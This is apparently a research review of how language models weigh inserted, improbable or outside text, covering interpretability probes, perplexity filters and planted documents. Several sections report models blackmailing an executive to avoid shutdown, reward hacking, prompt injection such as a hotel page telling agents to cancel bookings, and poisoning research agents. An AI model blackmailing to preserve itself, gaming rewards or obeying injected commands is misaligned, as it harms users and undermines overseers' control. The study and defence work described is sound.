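Handwritten sentences and the other off-policy sentences barely changed how often the models resorted to blackmail. Resampled sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. The results were similar in a whistleblowing scenario. They also held when the researchers inserted sentences at random points instead of the points that mattered most to the decision.

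That looks like strong evidence of discounting. But Macar and colleagues also had a language model assess whether, in the 128 characters after each insertion, the tested model ignored the inserted sentence, acknowledged it but kept to its plan, or changed its plan. They did the same for mathematics problems.

| Task and inserted sentence | No effect | Acknowledged | Changed the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
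| Blackmail, handwritten | 24.5% | 10.7% | 64.7% |
| Blackmail, resampled | 11.4% | 21.1% | 67.4% |
| Whistleblowing, handwritten | 14.0% | 7.5% | 78.5% |
| Whistleblowing, resampled | 7.1% | 5.5% | 87.4% |
| Mathematics, handwritten | 9.2% | 26.2% | 64.7% |
| Mathematics, resampled | 32.3% | 12.6% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, the models ignored handwritten sentences about twice as often as resampled ones, but still responded to three quarters of the handwritten ones. They changed their plan almost equally often after either kind. In mathematics, by contrast, the models ignored resampled sentences more than three times as often as handwritten ones. This reversal shouldn't happen if models give all off-policy text less weight.

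A new plan also isn't necessarily a better one, which helps to explain the gap between the immediate effects and the final decisions. In one published example, the model was thinking about the passcode the executive needed for the shutdown. After the handwritten question "But wait, is this really the right approach?", it turned to ways of using his affair against him. In a resampled example, the model was considering whether the executive's lover might have his passcode. It then wrote "However, that's speculative" and moved on to a harmless plan, emailing the board about the business risks of the shutdown.

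### Probability or content?

A resampled sentence has exactly the same effect as the same words typed by a researcher at the same point in the text, so the advantage of the resampled sentences must come from their wording or content. They were more probable, but they also fitted the situation better and could differ in meaning.

The handwritten example of a pause is "Wait, let me think about this more carefully", and the resampled example is "Alternatively, suggest a delay to reassess." Only the second proposes an alternative to blackmail. The researchers matched sentences by comparing numerical representations of their meaning, a method too crude to exclude such differences. The proposal could give the second sentence more influence however natural either one sounds, just as a colleague who suggests a specific alternative will have more influence than one who only says "think carefully".

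Macar and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of probability by having an AI agent write the inserted sentences with access to the model's token probabilities. These sentences still had less effect than the resampled ones. The researchers suggest that a sentence's fit with the model's distribution matters more than its raw probability. The agent's sentences may also have been less specific.

Probable sentences can also have little influence. The models often wrote that they had to survive, for example that survival took precedence over ethics. When the researchers removed such statements, the models usually tried to restore the idea one to four times before dropping it, and the decision to blackmail hardly changed. Inserting statements about survival, whether handwritten or resampled, also had little effect. Sentences that worked out a plan had more influence on the decision.

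A third experiment in the study shows that reasoning inserted into a model's turn can also influence its answer. The researchers gave a small DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and selected 40 chains of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then cut each chain at different points, put the first part into the model's turn under the same question without the hint, and had the model finish it 100 times. The more of the chain the model received, the more often it gave the hinted answer. This increase was usually gradual, without a sudden jump at any one sentence, and the model did not immediately correct the bias.

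The same model had written these borrowed passages, so their style was familiar, but the missing hint had shaped their content. The model would have been less likely to reason this way from the question alone. It still built on the passages, much as Opus often did with arguments for a game or hobby it didn't prefer.

### When inserted text works better

A comparison of steering methods from 2026 gave the opposite result to the blackmail experiment. The researchers used DeepSeek R1 in a blackmail scenario and tried three ways of changing its reasoning while it was still writing:

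1. When a telltale word such as "leverage" or "pressure" appeared, they replaced it with a prepared text that steered the model away from blackmail.
2. They inserted the same kind of text at random points, about once in every tenth of the reasoning.
3. When a telltale word appeared, they went back and had the model write the passage again until the word was gone, with up to ten attempts.

The third method, resampling, is the on-policy one, and it was ineffective. Random insertion prevented more blackmail, even though the model was unlikely to have written the prepared text itself and the insertions often came at awkward moments. Random insertion also helped when the prompt already contained the researchers' best instructions. In a test of reward hacking (cheating to get a good score on a task), replacing the telltale words worked best and resampling again achieved little.

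The two studies use resampling in different ways. Macar and colleagues generated many sentences and kept those with a meaning they wanted, so their method added a doubt or an alternative to the reasoning. The steering experiment only rejected passages with certain words. According to the researchers, it failed because a model already heading towards blackmail can avoid the word "leverage" and describe the same threat in other terms.

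The inserted texts also differed. Macar and colleagues tested single sentences, many of them vague, such as "Actually, I'm not sure about this." The steering texts pointed towards a particular outcome and could appear many times in one chain of thought. Repetition gives the model more chances to change course. It also makes the later copies less surprising, but the first is still foreign to the model's reasoning.

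So an improbable insertion can outweigh the model's own plan if it is explicit and frequent enough, and a probable sentence can fail to change the model's behavior if it leaves the plan intact. Neither study varied a sentence's probability while keeping its meaning and position fixed. The rewording test by Wang and colleagues came closer, but it used questions of taste rather than blackmail scenarios.

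## How surprise and authorship are represented inside the network

When a model acts on an improbable sentence in its input, its answer doesn't show whether the network represented the sentence as improbable. Researchers can sometimes find out by reading and changing the numbers inside the network.

### Activations, heads and probes

A language model passes every token through a stack of layers. After each layer, the network holds a long list of numbers for that token, called its activations. A layer has two main parts, attention heads and neurons. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. GPT-2 XL, a small model from 2019, has 1,200 of them in total. The neurons work on each token separately and seem to store much of what the model has learned.

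A list of activations can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions, and a property such as "this word was unexpected" may correspond to a direction in that space. Researchers look for such a direction with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activations. They adjust the weights on labelled examples until the sum predicts the property. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers push the activations along the direction, copy in activations from another text, or switch off an attention head, and see whether the output changes.

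### A signal that tracks surprise

G. and Lindsey grouped tokens by surprisal and averaged each group's activations at layer 21 of 80 in Llama-3.1-70B. The averages lay in order along a curve, from predictable tokens to surprising ones. So the network represents how unexpected the latest token was.

The model also uses this record of surprise. When the researchers pushed the activations towards the surprising end, the model spread its next prediction over more tokens, and pushing them towards the predictable end concentrated it on fewer. The chat model's record of its own uncertainty was just as easy to find, but changing it had little effect.

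Real words had a similar effect. The researchers took a fixed context, added one token that ranged from the model's favourite to a fairly unlikely one, and measured how the entropy of the next prediction changed. If H is the entropy before the token, S the token's surprisal and ΔH the change in entropy, then roughly:

ΔH / H ≈ a · (S − H) / H + β

Entropy is the expected surprisal, so the fraction on the right measures how much more surprising the token was than expected. If a is 0.2, β is zero, H is 2 nats and the token's surprisal is 6 nats, the fraction is 2 and entropy rises by 40 percent, to 2.8 nats. The sensitivity a was similar in the base model and the chat model. In chat format, however, β was strongly negative, so the model became more certain even after a token exactly as surprising as expected.

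A model's prediction of the next word can become less certain after a surprising word without the model giving that word less weight. For example, after a witness's rare surname, a model can spread probability over many possible next words and still predict that the name will appear again later.

The record also depends on who wrote the text. G. and Lindsey had the chat model read conversations in which either it or a small Qwen model had written the assistant's replies. The curves for the two kinds of text lay in almost unrelated directions, although the same model read both in the same format. The small model's replies were probably also worse, so authorship may not be the only cause.

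### Checking a word against an earlier plan

When a model has to say whether a word was its own, it could simply disown whatever surprised it. It could also compare the word with what it had been about to say. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, looked for this second process in nine Claude models and some variants of them. The experiment has four steps:

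1. The model reads a sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", and has to give the word it thinks of.
2. The experimenter fills in the answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread".
3. Asked whether it meant to say that, the model typically calls the word an accident.
4. The experimenter repeats the conversation but adds the activation pattern for "bread" to the network's activations on the sentence, before the answer. If this works, the model now says that it meant the word and makes up a reason for it.

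The pattern for "bread" came from the activations just before the model replied to "Tell me about bread", minus the average for 100 other words.

Lindsey tested 50 random sentence-word pairs under three conditions: with no added pattern, with the pattern for the filled-in word, and with the pattern for some other word. With the matching pattern, the share of replies that called the word an accident was lower than in either of the other conditions. The reduction was largest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, but many other models showed some. Adding the pattern only after the answer, on the question about whether the word was an accident, had no similar effect. Lindsey also checked whether the model could still repeat the sentence, in case the pattern had overwritten it.

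The visible text was the same in every condition, so the verdict must depend partly on what the network had stored before the word appeared. Surprise could still be the cause. The pattern came from moments when the model was about to talk about bread, so adding it probably made "bread" a more likely answer, and a model that disowns surprising words would then be less likely to disown it. Lindsey suggests that some attention heads check how likely the word was, given the earlier prediction, but does not identify them.

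G. and Lindsey came closer to separating the two explanations. They asked Llama-3.1-70B to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, and started its answer with "Haggis is". They then asked the model whether someone had prefilled the opening. Across five topics where short prefills reliably triggered detection, it gave "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. The researchers next replaced what the network had stored for the user's question with what it stores for a request to describe haggis. The probability fell below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth, although the text had not changed. When the model had chosen its own topic, the researchers could make it report a nonexistent prefill by substituting what the network stores for a different request. This worked on all eight topics they tried.

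The replacement worked even when made after the answer, just before the verdict, so the network seems to make the comparison only when it has to report on it.

Finally, they split the effect of the replacement into the part along the directions that record surprise and entropy, and the rest. The first part alone left the verdict unchanged, and the second reproduced the full effect, so the verdict in this model does not depend on the surprise signal. But the prompts were simple and the prefills changed the topic, so a model might still use surprise to detect a prefill that differs only in style.

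### How reliable are these reports?

The success rate that people usually quote from Lindsey's paper comes from a different test. In that test, the experimenter told the model that someone might insert a "thought" into its network, added the pattern for a word in half of the trials, and asked whether the model noticed anything. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 noticed the insertion and named the word in about 20 percent of trials. The standard Claude models raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an insertion.

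In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated this test with 821 words on two large open models. At the most favourable layer, Qwen3-235B reported an insertion in 53.9 percent of its coherent replies and Llama 3.1 405B in 31.7 percent, again with no false alarms. But neither model named the right word more than 14 percent of the time at any layer, and 74.8 percent of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". They conclude that models can detect that something is unusual without being able to identify it.

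Some of the positive answers did not depend on detecting the inserted pattern. At many layers, a model with an inserted pattern was as likely to say that *another* model had received a thought, about which it had no evidence, as to say that it had received one itself. At one setting, Qwen said 29 percent of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16 percent of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported real insertions more often than this at the same setting, so Lederman and Mahowald still think that part of the effect is genuine, but they have become more cautious about its nature. In an earlier version of *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection*, they took the gap between a model's reports about itself and about another model as a sign of direct access to its own states. They lost confidence in this interpretation when a longer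 prompt about the model itself reduced its reports in much the same way as asking about another model.

These objections have less force against the experiment with "bread", because they come from work that did not repeat it. If an added pattern merely made models agree to strange claims, or let them detect only that something was disturbed, the pattern for a random word should have worked as well as the matching one. A stronger worry is that the method is artificial, since networks never encounter added patterns in ordinary use. Lindsey also used only one or a few wordings for each test.

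### Competition between memory and context

A model that reads "The capital of France is Rome" and then has to name the capital has two answers available. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, traced how GPT-2 XL and GPT-J arrive at one of them. They switched off parts of each network, blocked the flow of information between tokens, and watched how the probability of the answer changed. They describe three stages:

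- In the early layers, the network adds associations to the words, such as what it has learned about France.
- In the middle layers, attention heads carry the question to the last token, where the answer will appear.
- In the later layers, attention heads fetch the answer. *Memory heads* bring in "Paris" and *context heads* bring in "Rome".

Switching off one set of attention heads in eight models raised the average share of answers based on memory from 49.7 to 93.7 percent. Switching off a different set raised the share based on context from 50.3 to 88.8 percent. When the input contained both a true and a false statement, GPT-2 XL gave the true answer 97.6 percent of the time, but it copied the answer from the true statement instead of retrieving it from memory.

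On this account, the memory heads can override "Rome" simply by strongly promoting another answer, so the network doesn't need to detect that "Rome" is surprising. This would explain why models resist false documents mainly when they would answer confidently without them.

Attention heads are less specialised than their names suggest. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) studied Gemma-2b with false claims in a single sentence and in a coherent paragraph. Two of the four most influential context heads for the single sentence had the opposite effect with the paragraph. The effects of changing several heads were also not additive. With a false paragraph, the model gave the true answer a probability of 0.03. Changing the most effective head raised this to 0.12 and changing the best three raised it to 0.24, but changing the best ten raised it only to 0.14.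 Each head takes its input from earlier layers, so changing one head can alter what later heads do.

Jeripity Venkata cites later experiments that found a document can lose influence in two ways. Attention heads can fail to retain its content while the model writes, and neurons can overwrite that content with learned facts.

Instead of looking for the parts that supply each answer, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, looked for the place where the network chooses between them. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on prompts with a false statement, such as "Paris is in England", a question, and an instruction to use or ignore the statement. Layers 12 to 16 turned out to register the instruction, and the answer itself appeared only later, at around layer 24. At layer 16, the researchers found a single direction that controls the choice. If h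 stands for the activations of the last token and u for the direction, with a length of 1, they replaced h with:

h − (u · h) u + c u

The middle term removes whatever the network had stored along the direction, and the last term replaces it with a chosen number, c. The model should answer "England" when c = 6 and "France" when c = −6.

Minder and colleagues counted a question as correct only if the model gave both answers at the right settings. When they set this one number and gave no written instructions, the model scored 83 percent, compared with 95 percent with written instructions. The ordinary chat version, which had not been trained on the task, scored 73 percent when they set the number, far better than it did with written instructions. They found similar directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B.

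This direction fits the behavioural evidence that the user's instruction usually matters most. But the experiments varied the instruction while keeping the false statement the same, so they are not evidence that a more surprising statement would make the model rely more on memory.

Other changes to the prompt can also easily shift the balance. *Memory vs. Context?* tracked the two answers through 31 models and found that one clearly pulled ahead of the other only in the second half of the network. Rephrasing the question could change how often a model answered from memory by as much as 95 percentage points. In another test, the researchers put a passage of about 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question. Pythia-2.8B then followed the false statement 93 percent of the time, up from 29 percent. In some other model families, the same kind of passage lowered this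 rate by up to 39 points. Surprisal can't explain these changes, because the false statement came before the passage and so had the same surprisal with or without it.

### Who is speaking?

The network must also infer who wrote each part of its input. Software inserts the role tags, so they reliably identify the author in ordinary use. But users' messages also have a recognizable style, so a probe trained on normal conversations couldn't show whether the network relies on the tags or the style.

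Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, solved this problem by training their probes on non-conversational web text. They placed each passage under each of five tags: system, user, the model's reasoning, the model's answer, and tool. They then trained the probes to identify the tag from the activations. Because the passage was the same under every tag, the probes could learn only how the tags affected the activations.

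The researchers then applied the probes to a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Under the correct tags, the probes estimated an average probability of 85 percent that the model's reasoning was reasoning, compared with 3 percent for the user's words and 5 percent for the final answers. The figure for the reasoning was 83 percent with all tags removed and 85 percent with the entire conversation under user tags. Under user tags, the probes estimated only a 2 percent probability that the same passages were the user's words.

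In a larger test with 200 real conversations and four models, user messages placed under a tool tag still registered as the user's at 76 to 88 percent, and as tool output at no more than 20 percent. Style and tags therefore seem to move the activations in the same direction, and when they conflict, style has the larger effect.

Text that resembles a model's private reasoning can be improbable without losing influence. People hardly ever write this way, so such a passage is very improbable in a user's turn, and the network attributes it to the usual source of such text, the model itself. The same kind of inference identified the fabulist, but here the tag should have been enough to identify the source. Models also followed text that they took for their own reasoning about as often when its argument was absurd as when it was plausible.

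The most striking probe results come from one conversation. The four models have between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and larger ones may separate the roles better. A probe with five options must assign every passage to one of them, even if the network represents the passage as something in between, such as a user imitating a model. Ye and colleagues partly address this concern by showing that the probes' readings predicted the models' later behavior.

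Further training can make a model's response to its own text depend less on tags. G. and Lindsey examined OLMo-3 32B, whose developers have released versions from each stage of training. After instruction tuning, its predictions were more certain when it read its own text than when it read other models' text, but only under the assistant tag. After preference alignment, the difference also appeared under the user tag and without tags. Among models from several developers, the difference grew with size, from almost nothing at 2 billion parameters to between 0.1 and 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. A large chat model can therefore respond to its own style of writing regardless of the tags, which may help explain why a change of style made Claude models more likely to disown a prefill in the tests by Wang and colleagues.

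### Does anything turn surprising words down?

The closest candidate for a mechanism that discounts improbable text is a small group of neurons in the last layer. They are called entropy neurons because they change how widely the model spreads its probabilities but have little effect on which token ranks first. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, tested whether these neurons suppress the copying of false statements. They gave models prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of" and fixed the entropy neurons at their average activity, so that they could no longer respond to the text.

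In Phi-1.5, a small model from Microsoft, this meant fixing 12 neurons. Among the prompts where the model had given neither the true answer nor the false one, 2.5 percent now produced the false one, compared with 0.3 percent when the researchers fixed 12 random neurons. Among the prompts it had answered from memory, 0.4 percent switched to the false answer, compared with 0.2 percent for the random neurons. The shifts reported for three other models were between 2 and 6.2 percent. These neurons therefore seem to restrain copying, but only slightly.

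It is also unclear what these neurons respond to. For every prompt, Tighidet and colleagues chose the false answers that the model gave the lowest probability, so they had no mildly surprising statements for comparison. The neurons may restrain the copying of probable statements just as much.

None of these studies found a signal that lowers the weight of tokens because they are surprising, but none ran the experiment that would reveal one. With G. and Lindsey's method, a researcher could raise the surprise signal on a single word in a document, such as the name that answers a question, without changing the word. If the model then gave that name less often, its network would be discounting the word for being surprising. G. and Lindsey's own experiments measured only how certain the model was about what came next.

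## What improbability is worth in deciding whether to trust outside text

Suppose an AI agent planning a trip opens a hotel's web page, which says that the pool is closed until May and that any AI system reading the page should cancel the guest's other bookings. The agent has to decide separately whether to believe the statement about the pool and whether to obey the instruction. It should believe the statement if it is probably true, but it should obey the instruction only if it came from someone with the right to give it, and the author of a hotel's web page has no such right.

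Developers intend their models to rank instructions by source. As Ye and colleagues describe it, the system prompt outranks the user's messages, and the model should treat tool results, including web pages, as information and never as commands. This ranking does not depend on surprisal. If a user asks for a soup recipe written as a tax form, the model should comply, even though the request is very improbable. "Please forward this to your colleagues" is a predictable way to end an email, but an agent asked to summarise the email should not forward it.

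Improbability looks more useful for deciding what to believe. If false or planted text were usually harder to predict than honest text, a model could flag it using the probabilities it already computes.

### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter flags text whose perplexity under some language model is above a threshold. Researchers proposed such filters in 2023 against attacks in which a program searched for a string of characters that would get a chatbot to answer a request it normally refused. The strings looked like gibberish. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) set the threshold at the highest perplexity found in a set of harmful requests without such strings. The filter caught nearly every request that had one.

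They also tried a version that examines ten tokens at a time, because a short oddity may barely change the perplexity of a long text, as with "Peru" in the 100-token passage about Paris. In a ten-token window around that word, perplexity would rise from 2.8 to about 4.9. But a witness's rare but correct surname, with a surprisal of 30 bits, would raise it to about 20 in the same position, so any threshold low enough to flag "Peru" would also flag the surname.

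The whole-text filter wrongly flagged 6 percent of ordinary requests and the windowed filter 9 percent, with 16 percent for one of the five models. Jain and colleagues considered rejecting about one ordinary request in ten unworkable, and suggested using the flag to trigger other checks instead.

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, examined which ordinary prompts a perplexity filter would mistake for attacks. They scored about 175,000 ordinary prompts with GPT-2 and found some with ten times the perplexity of the attacks. These were often very short, or contained code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English. A classifier that used both length and perplexity largely avoided these mistakes, because the attack strings made prompts longer. It caught 355 of 359 machine-made attacks in the test set, but none of the 23 written by people,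 because those consisted of normal sentences.

*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives a small example of why perplexity is a poor guide to meaning. GPT-2's perplexity was 137 for "This film is good", 237 for "This film is bad" and 1,045 for "This film is goodd". The typo raises perplexity far more than changing "good" to "bad" does, even though only the change to "bad" alters the meaning, by reversing it.

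Later attacks have mostly confirmed this weakness. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a perplexity filter against attacks written in fluent prose. The filter flagged none of the 3,000 test records at any of five thresholds, although 346 of them were successful attacks. The paper does not attribute this failure to a design flaw, since the filter still detects gibberish.

Perplexity is also a poor way to detect planted documents. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) compared the perplexity of genuine passages with that of passages written to spoil a model's answers. On a set of general questions, perplexity would identify the planted passage in a random pair of one planted and one genuine passage about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The perplexity of genuine web text varies so much that planted text falls well within its range. On a set of financial texts,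 the planted passages were more fluent than the genuine ones, so a filter that flagged high perplexity missed all of them. Flagging low perplexity instead would have removed genuine passages too.

The method makes more sense where normal text is very uniform. *Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (2026) applies it to computer system logs, using a model that is trained on normal entries and conditioned on the preceding log history. The method treats an entry as a sign of an attack if its perplexity exceeds a threshold. Programs write logs with a small vocabulary and in regular patterns, so an unusual log entry is better evidence of an attack than an unusual sentence on the web. The method still depends on attacks leaving unusual entries.

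### What a flag is worth

Suppose that someone who wants to mislead the model has altered 1 percent of a collection of 10,000 documents. A filter flags 80 percent of the altered documents (80 of 100) and 5 percent of the sound ones (495 of 9,900), so only 80 of the 575 flagged documents, or 14 percent, are altered. The table shows what happens when the altered text becomes more fluent and the filter treats sound documents as before.

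| Share of altered documents flagged | Altered documents flagged | Sound documents flagged | Share of flagged documents that are altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 5% | 5 | 495 | 1% |
| 1% | 1 | 495 | 0.2% |

If the filter flags 80 percent of bad documents and 5 percent of sound ones, a flag multiplies the odds that a document is bad by 16. If it flags only 5 percent of bad documents, a flagged document is as likely to be bad as any other. If it flags 1 percent of them, as might happen with the financial texts, a flagged document is less likely than average to be bad. Whoever writes the altered text can partly control how often the filter flags it.

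Whether to discard flagged documents depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Discarding all those in the first row would remove 80 bad documents but lose 495 sound ones, which is worthwhile only if a bad document does more than about six times as much harm as the loss of a sound one. That could be true of drug doses, but it is unlikely for restaurant reviews. Checking the flagged documents is a better use of the filter, because it would find 80 of the 100 bad documents and require reading less than 6 percent of the collection.

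The 495 sound documents flagged by mistake would include a disproportionate number written in rare languages, in dialect or by people who spell badly. Models can also reject news that is accurate but improbable, as ChatGPT did with reports of Maduro's capture.

A model's mistake is harder to notice when it accepts a familiar-sounding falsehood, because nothing about the falsehood looks wrong. On the ClashEval question about a maximum drug dose, GPT-4o rejected the document's figure when the researchers had multiplied it by ten but accepted it when they had raised it by half. It caught only the error that a pharmacist would have spotted at once. A stricter threshold for rejecting improbable text would catch more such errors, but it would also reject more true statements that are equally surprising.

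### What makes a document convincing

Even without a filter, a model might give surprising documents less weight. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) tested this on disputed questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. The researchers gave models two paragraphs from real web pages, one supporting "yes" and the other "no". They paired each paragraph with at least five opposing ones, in both orders, and defined its win rate as the share of these trials in which the model's answer agreed with it.

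Perplexity had only a small effect on the win rate, and the size of the effect varied by model. Llama-2 Chat slightly preferred paragraphs with low perplexity. The paragraph's relevance to the question mattered much more for every model except GPT-4. When Wan and colleagues edited the paragraphs, the win rate rose substantially if they added a line at the top saying the text was about the question, but it stayed the same or fell if they added scientific references or made the tone more neutral. The models date from 2023, and the perplexities were computed with GPT-2, so the result is only a rough guide to how a current model treats text to which it assigns low probability.

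More recent work finds that presentation matters a great deal. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents that search for sources over many steps and then write a report. For each of 100 research tasks, a language model wrote documents that supported one false conclusion in different styles and under the names of different institutions. None of the agents' reports reached the false conclusion without these documents, but 54.7 percent did when the search results included just one.

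When the agents had three such documents, the figure was 61 percent if the documents looked like research papers, 53 percent for blogs, 44 percent for news articles and 37.5 percent for social media posts. Papers attributed to prestigious institutions were also more persuasive than those attributed to obscure ones (61 against 46 percent). This fits Du and colleagues' finding that formal wording and appeals to authority make false claims more persuasive. It seems to conflict with what Wan and colleagues found about style, but adding references to a web page is a much smaller change than turning a post into a paper, and the newer agents chose what to use from many sources.

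The same model could recognise a document as misleading when asked to check it, but still rely on it when writing a report. Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five models with access to search had each judged it misleading, and these five included all three models that ran the open-source agents. The false conclusion appeared in 85.5 percent of reports when the documents arrived just before the writing, but in 40.5 percent when they arrived before the research began, probably because the agents then had more opportunity to find contrary evidence.

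Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, found the same gap between checking and using in a simpler setting. They gave six models a workplace conversation in which four sources estimated the same quantity, for example the share of customers a company keeps. In the key comparison, an analyst disagreed with the other three and described a sound method. In some versions, the analyst's statistics were impossible. One reported a 95 percent confidence interval of 74.97 to 75.03 percent from a sample of 2,400 customers. The usual formula for half the width of such an interval is:

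1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) ≈ 0.017

The interval should therefore run from about 73.3 to 76.7 percent, and the reported interval is nearly 60 times too narrow. The analyst would have needed a sample of about 8 million to get an interval that narrow.

When the models reviewed the analyst's claim with impossible statistics on its own, they identified the flaw at least 95 percent of the time. When the claim appeared in a conversation, it was nearly as persuasive as one with valid statistics. On a scale from 0 (the model's estimate matches the other sources) to 1 (it matches the analyst), Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.67 with impossible statistics and 0.68 with valid ones. It questioned the impossible interval in only 15 percent of its chains of thought, and in about two thirds of those it still endorsed the analyst.

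The impossible claims differed from the valid ones by as little as two characters, so they sounded just as professional. Inappropriate technical jargon, by contrast, gave the analyst hardly any extra influence, so the models evidently responded to whether the method sounded right for the subject. In two open models, a probe could usually distinguish impossible statistics from valid ones when the model read the claim alone, but it did little better than chance when the model read the claim among other sources.

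Telling the models to check every source's numbers helped only partly. Pradhan and Goley conclude that such instructions produce blanket scepticism, because the instructions also reduced trust in valid statistics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fits that description well, since its score fell from 0.64 to 0.49 with impossible statistics and from 0.72 to 0.55 with valid ones. But Opus 4.5 was more selective, with its score falling by 0.24 with impossible statistics and by only 0.05 with valid ones.

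### Names and repetition

A source's name can affect which of two conflicting claims a model favors, even when the text stays the same. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models two tables with conflicting facts about an invented person, place or product. Both versions were equally plausible, and the models couldn't have learned the answer in training. The researchers then attributed each table to an invented source and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. Across the models, government agencies had the most influence, followed by newspapers, with private individuals and social media accounts last.

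Repetition reversed the models' preference for the government's table over a social media account's. When the social media table appeared twice and the government's once, all the models favoured the social media version, although the second copy added no evidence. Repetition shifted the probabilities by 30 points on average, and attributing the two copies to different accounts produced a similar shift of 34 points. But when the researchers named both accounts above a single copy, the shift was only 6 points, and the models still favoured the government. They were responding to how often the text appeared rather than how many sources supported it. Repetition also makes a claim more predictable, so discounting improbable text would not protect against it.

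Telling models to consider credibility and ignore repetition weakened repetition's effect but usually didn't restore the original order. Further training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained a small Gemma model to give the same answer probabilities whether or not a table was repeated, which, combined with a prompt about credibility, reduced the effect by up to 79 percent.

More false documents don't always have much more influence. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, going from one false document to five raised the open-source agents' rate of false conclusions by less than 4 percentage points, while Gemini Deep Research's rate rose from 27 percent with one document to 54 percent with three.

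Well-known names also affect real searches. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, had 12 models search the web for products, hotels and research papers. To work out which websites each model favoured, the researchers compared results that met the same requirements and appeared at the same position in the list. Ten models favoured Booking.com, for example, and half avoided Expedia.

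The researchers then looked at pairs in which one item met one more requirement than the other and the model chose only one of them. The median model chose the worse item 68 percent of the time when that item came from a site the model favoured and the better one came from a site it avoided, but only 2 percent of the time when the sites were reversed. Changing only the site's name on an item also changed how often models selected it, so better descriptions don't fully explain the preference. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) similarly found that a source's name can completely override the content, and that simple instructions often fail to correct this.

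### Relying on where text came from

If style, names and repetition all mislead models, a developer could instead rely on provenance, a record of where a text came from that is kept outside the text, such as a web address the browser logged. A line in the document saying that a famous institute wrote it doesn't count, because anyone can type that. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, the language model that wrote the false documents also supplied the institutions' names.

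Whether to trust an instruction depends mostly on its source, because authority depends on who is speaking. Role tags record the source, but models don't reliably follow them. As the role probes showed, models infer the speaker largely from style. Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to get agents to leak data through commands hidden in outside text. The attempts succeeded 2 percent of the time when the model was least likely to mistake the text's role, and 70 percent of the time when it was most likely to.

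Ye and colleagues also had a language model reword text that imitated a model's private reasoning, keeping the argument but removing the style. Compliance with harmful requests fell from 61 to 10 percent. The reworded text was probably more ordinary for a user's message or a web page, yet it had much less influence. An agent therefore can't count on becoming suspicious when text is out of place. Developers can also enforce the rule outside the model, for instance with software that blocks a cancellation until the user confirms it, regardless of what is on the hotel's page.

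Provenance matters most for belief when several documents agree. Suppose a claim starts at even odds, and an honest test is three times as likely to support it if it is true as if it is false. Four independent tests in its favour raise the odds to 81 to 1, a probability of about 99 percent. If one company ran a single favourable test and published it on four websites, the odds are only 3 to 1, or 75 percent.

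Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, prove that a reader can't always tell from the text whether documents come from independent sources or a single source. If the same words could have come from four testers or from one marketing department, no rule based only on the words can give the right answer in both cases. They propose grouping documents by recorded origin before the model reads them, removing the copies within each group, and giving each group one entry.

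How text is grouped into records has a large effect on a model's answer. Liu and colleagues showed four small models 160 words from a single document, either as one record or as four. Splitting the words into four records raised the probability of the answer they supported by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging material from four separate sources into one record lowered it by 9 to 32 points. Correctly labeling where text came from would therefore prevent a lot of double counting, but wrong labels could hide real agreement between sources.

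Provenance doesn't show whether a statement is true, since a government agency can publish an outdated figure and an anonymous post can be right. Schuster and colleagues decline to recommend any fixed ranking of sources, partly because individuals from marginalised groups may be more credible on some matters than the institutions that speak over them. Song and colleagues show that when a model relies on a trusted name, users can get a worse hotel from a favoured site. Verifying the sites' names would not have prevented this, since the sites were what they claimed to be.

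A model can use provenance to judge how much a source's record should count and how many independent sources there are, but someone still has to check the claim. Models are better at this when checking is the whole task. Zhu and colleagues added a second agent that checked each claim in a finished report. For one of the open-source systems, the rate of false conclusions fell from 60–76 percent to 20–58 percent, depending on the model. The checking agent searched the same collection as the first, so it may have found the planted documents again and taken them as confirmation.
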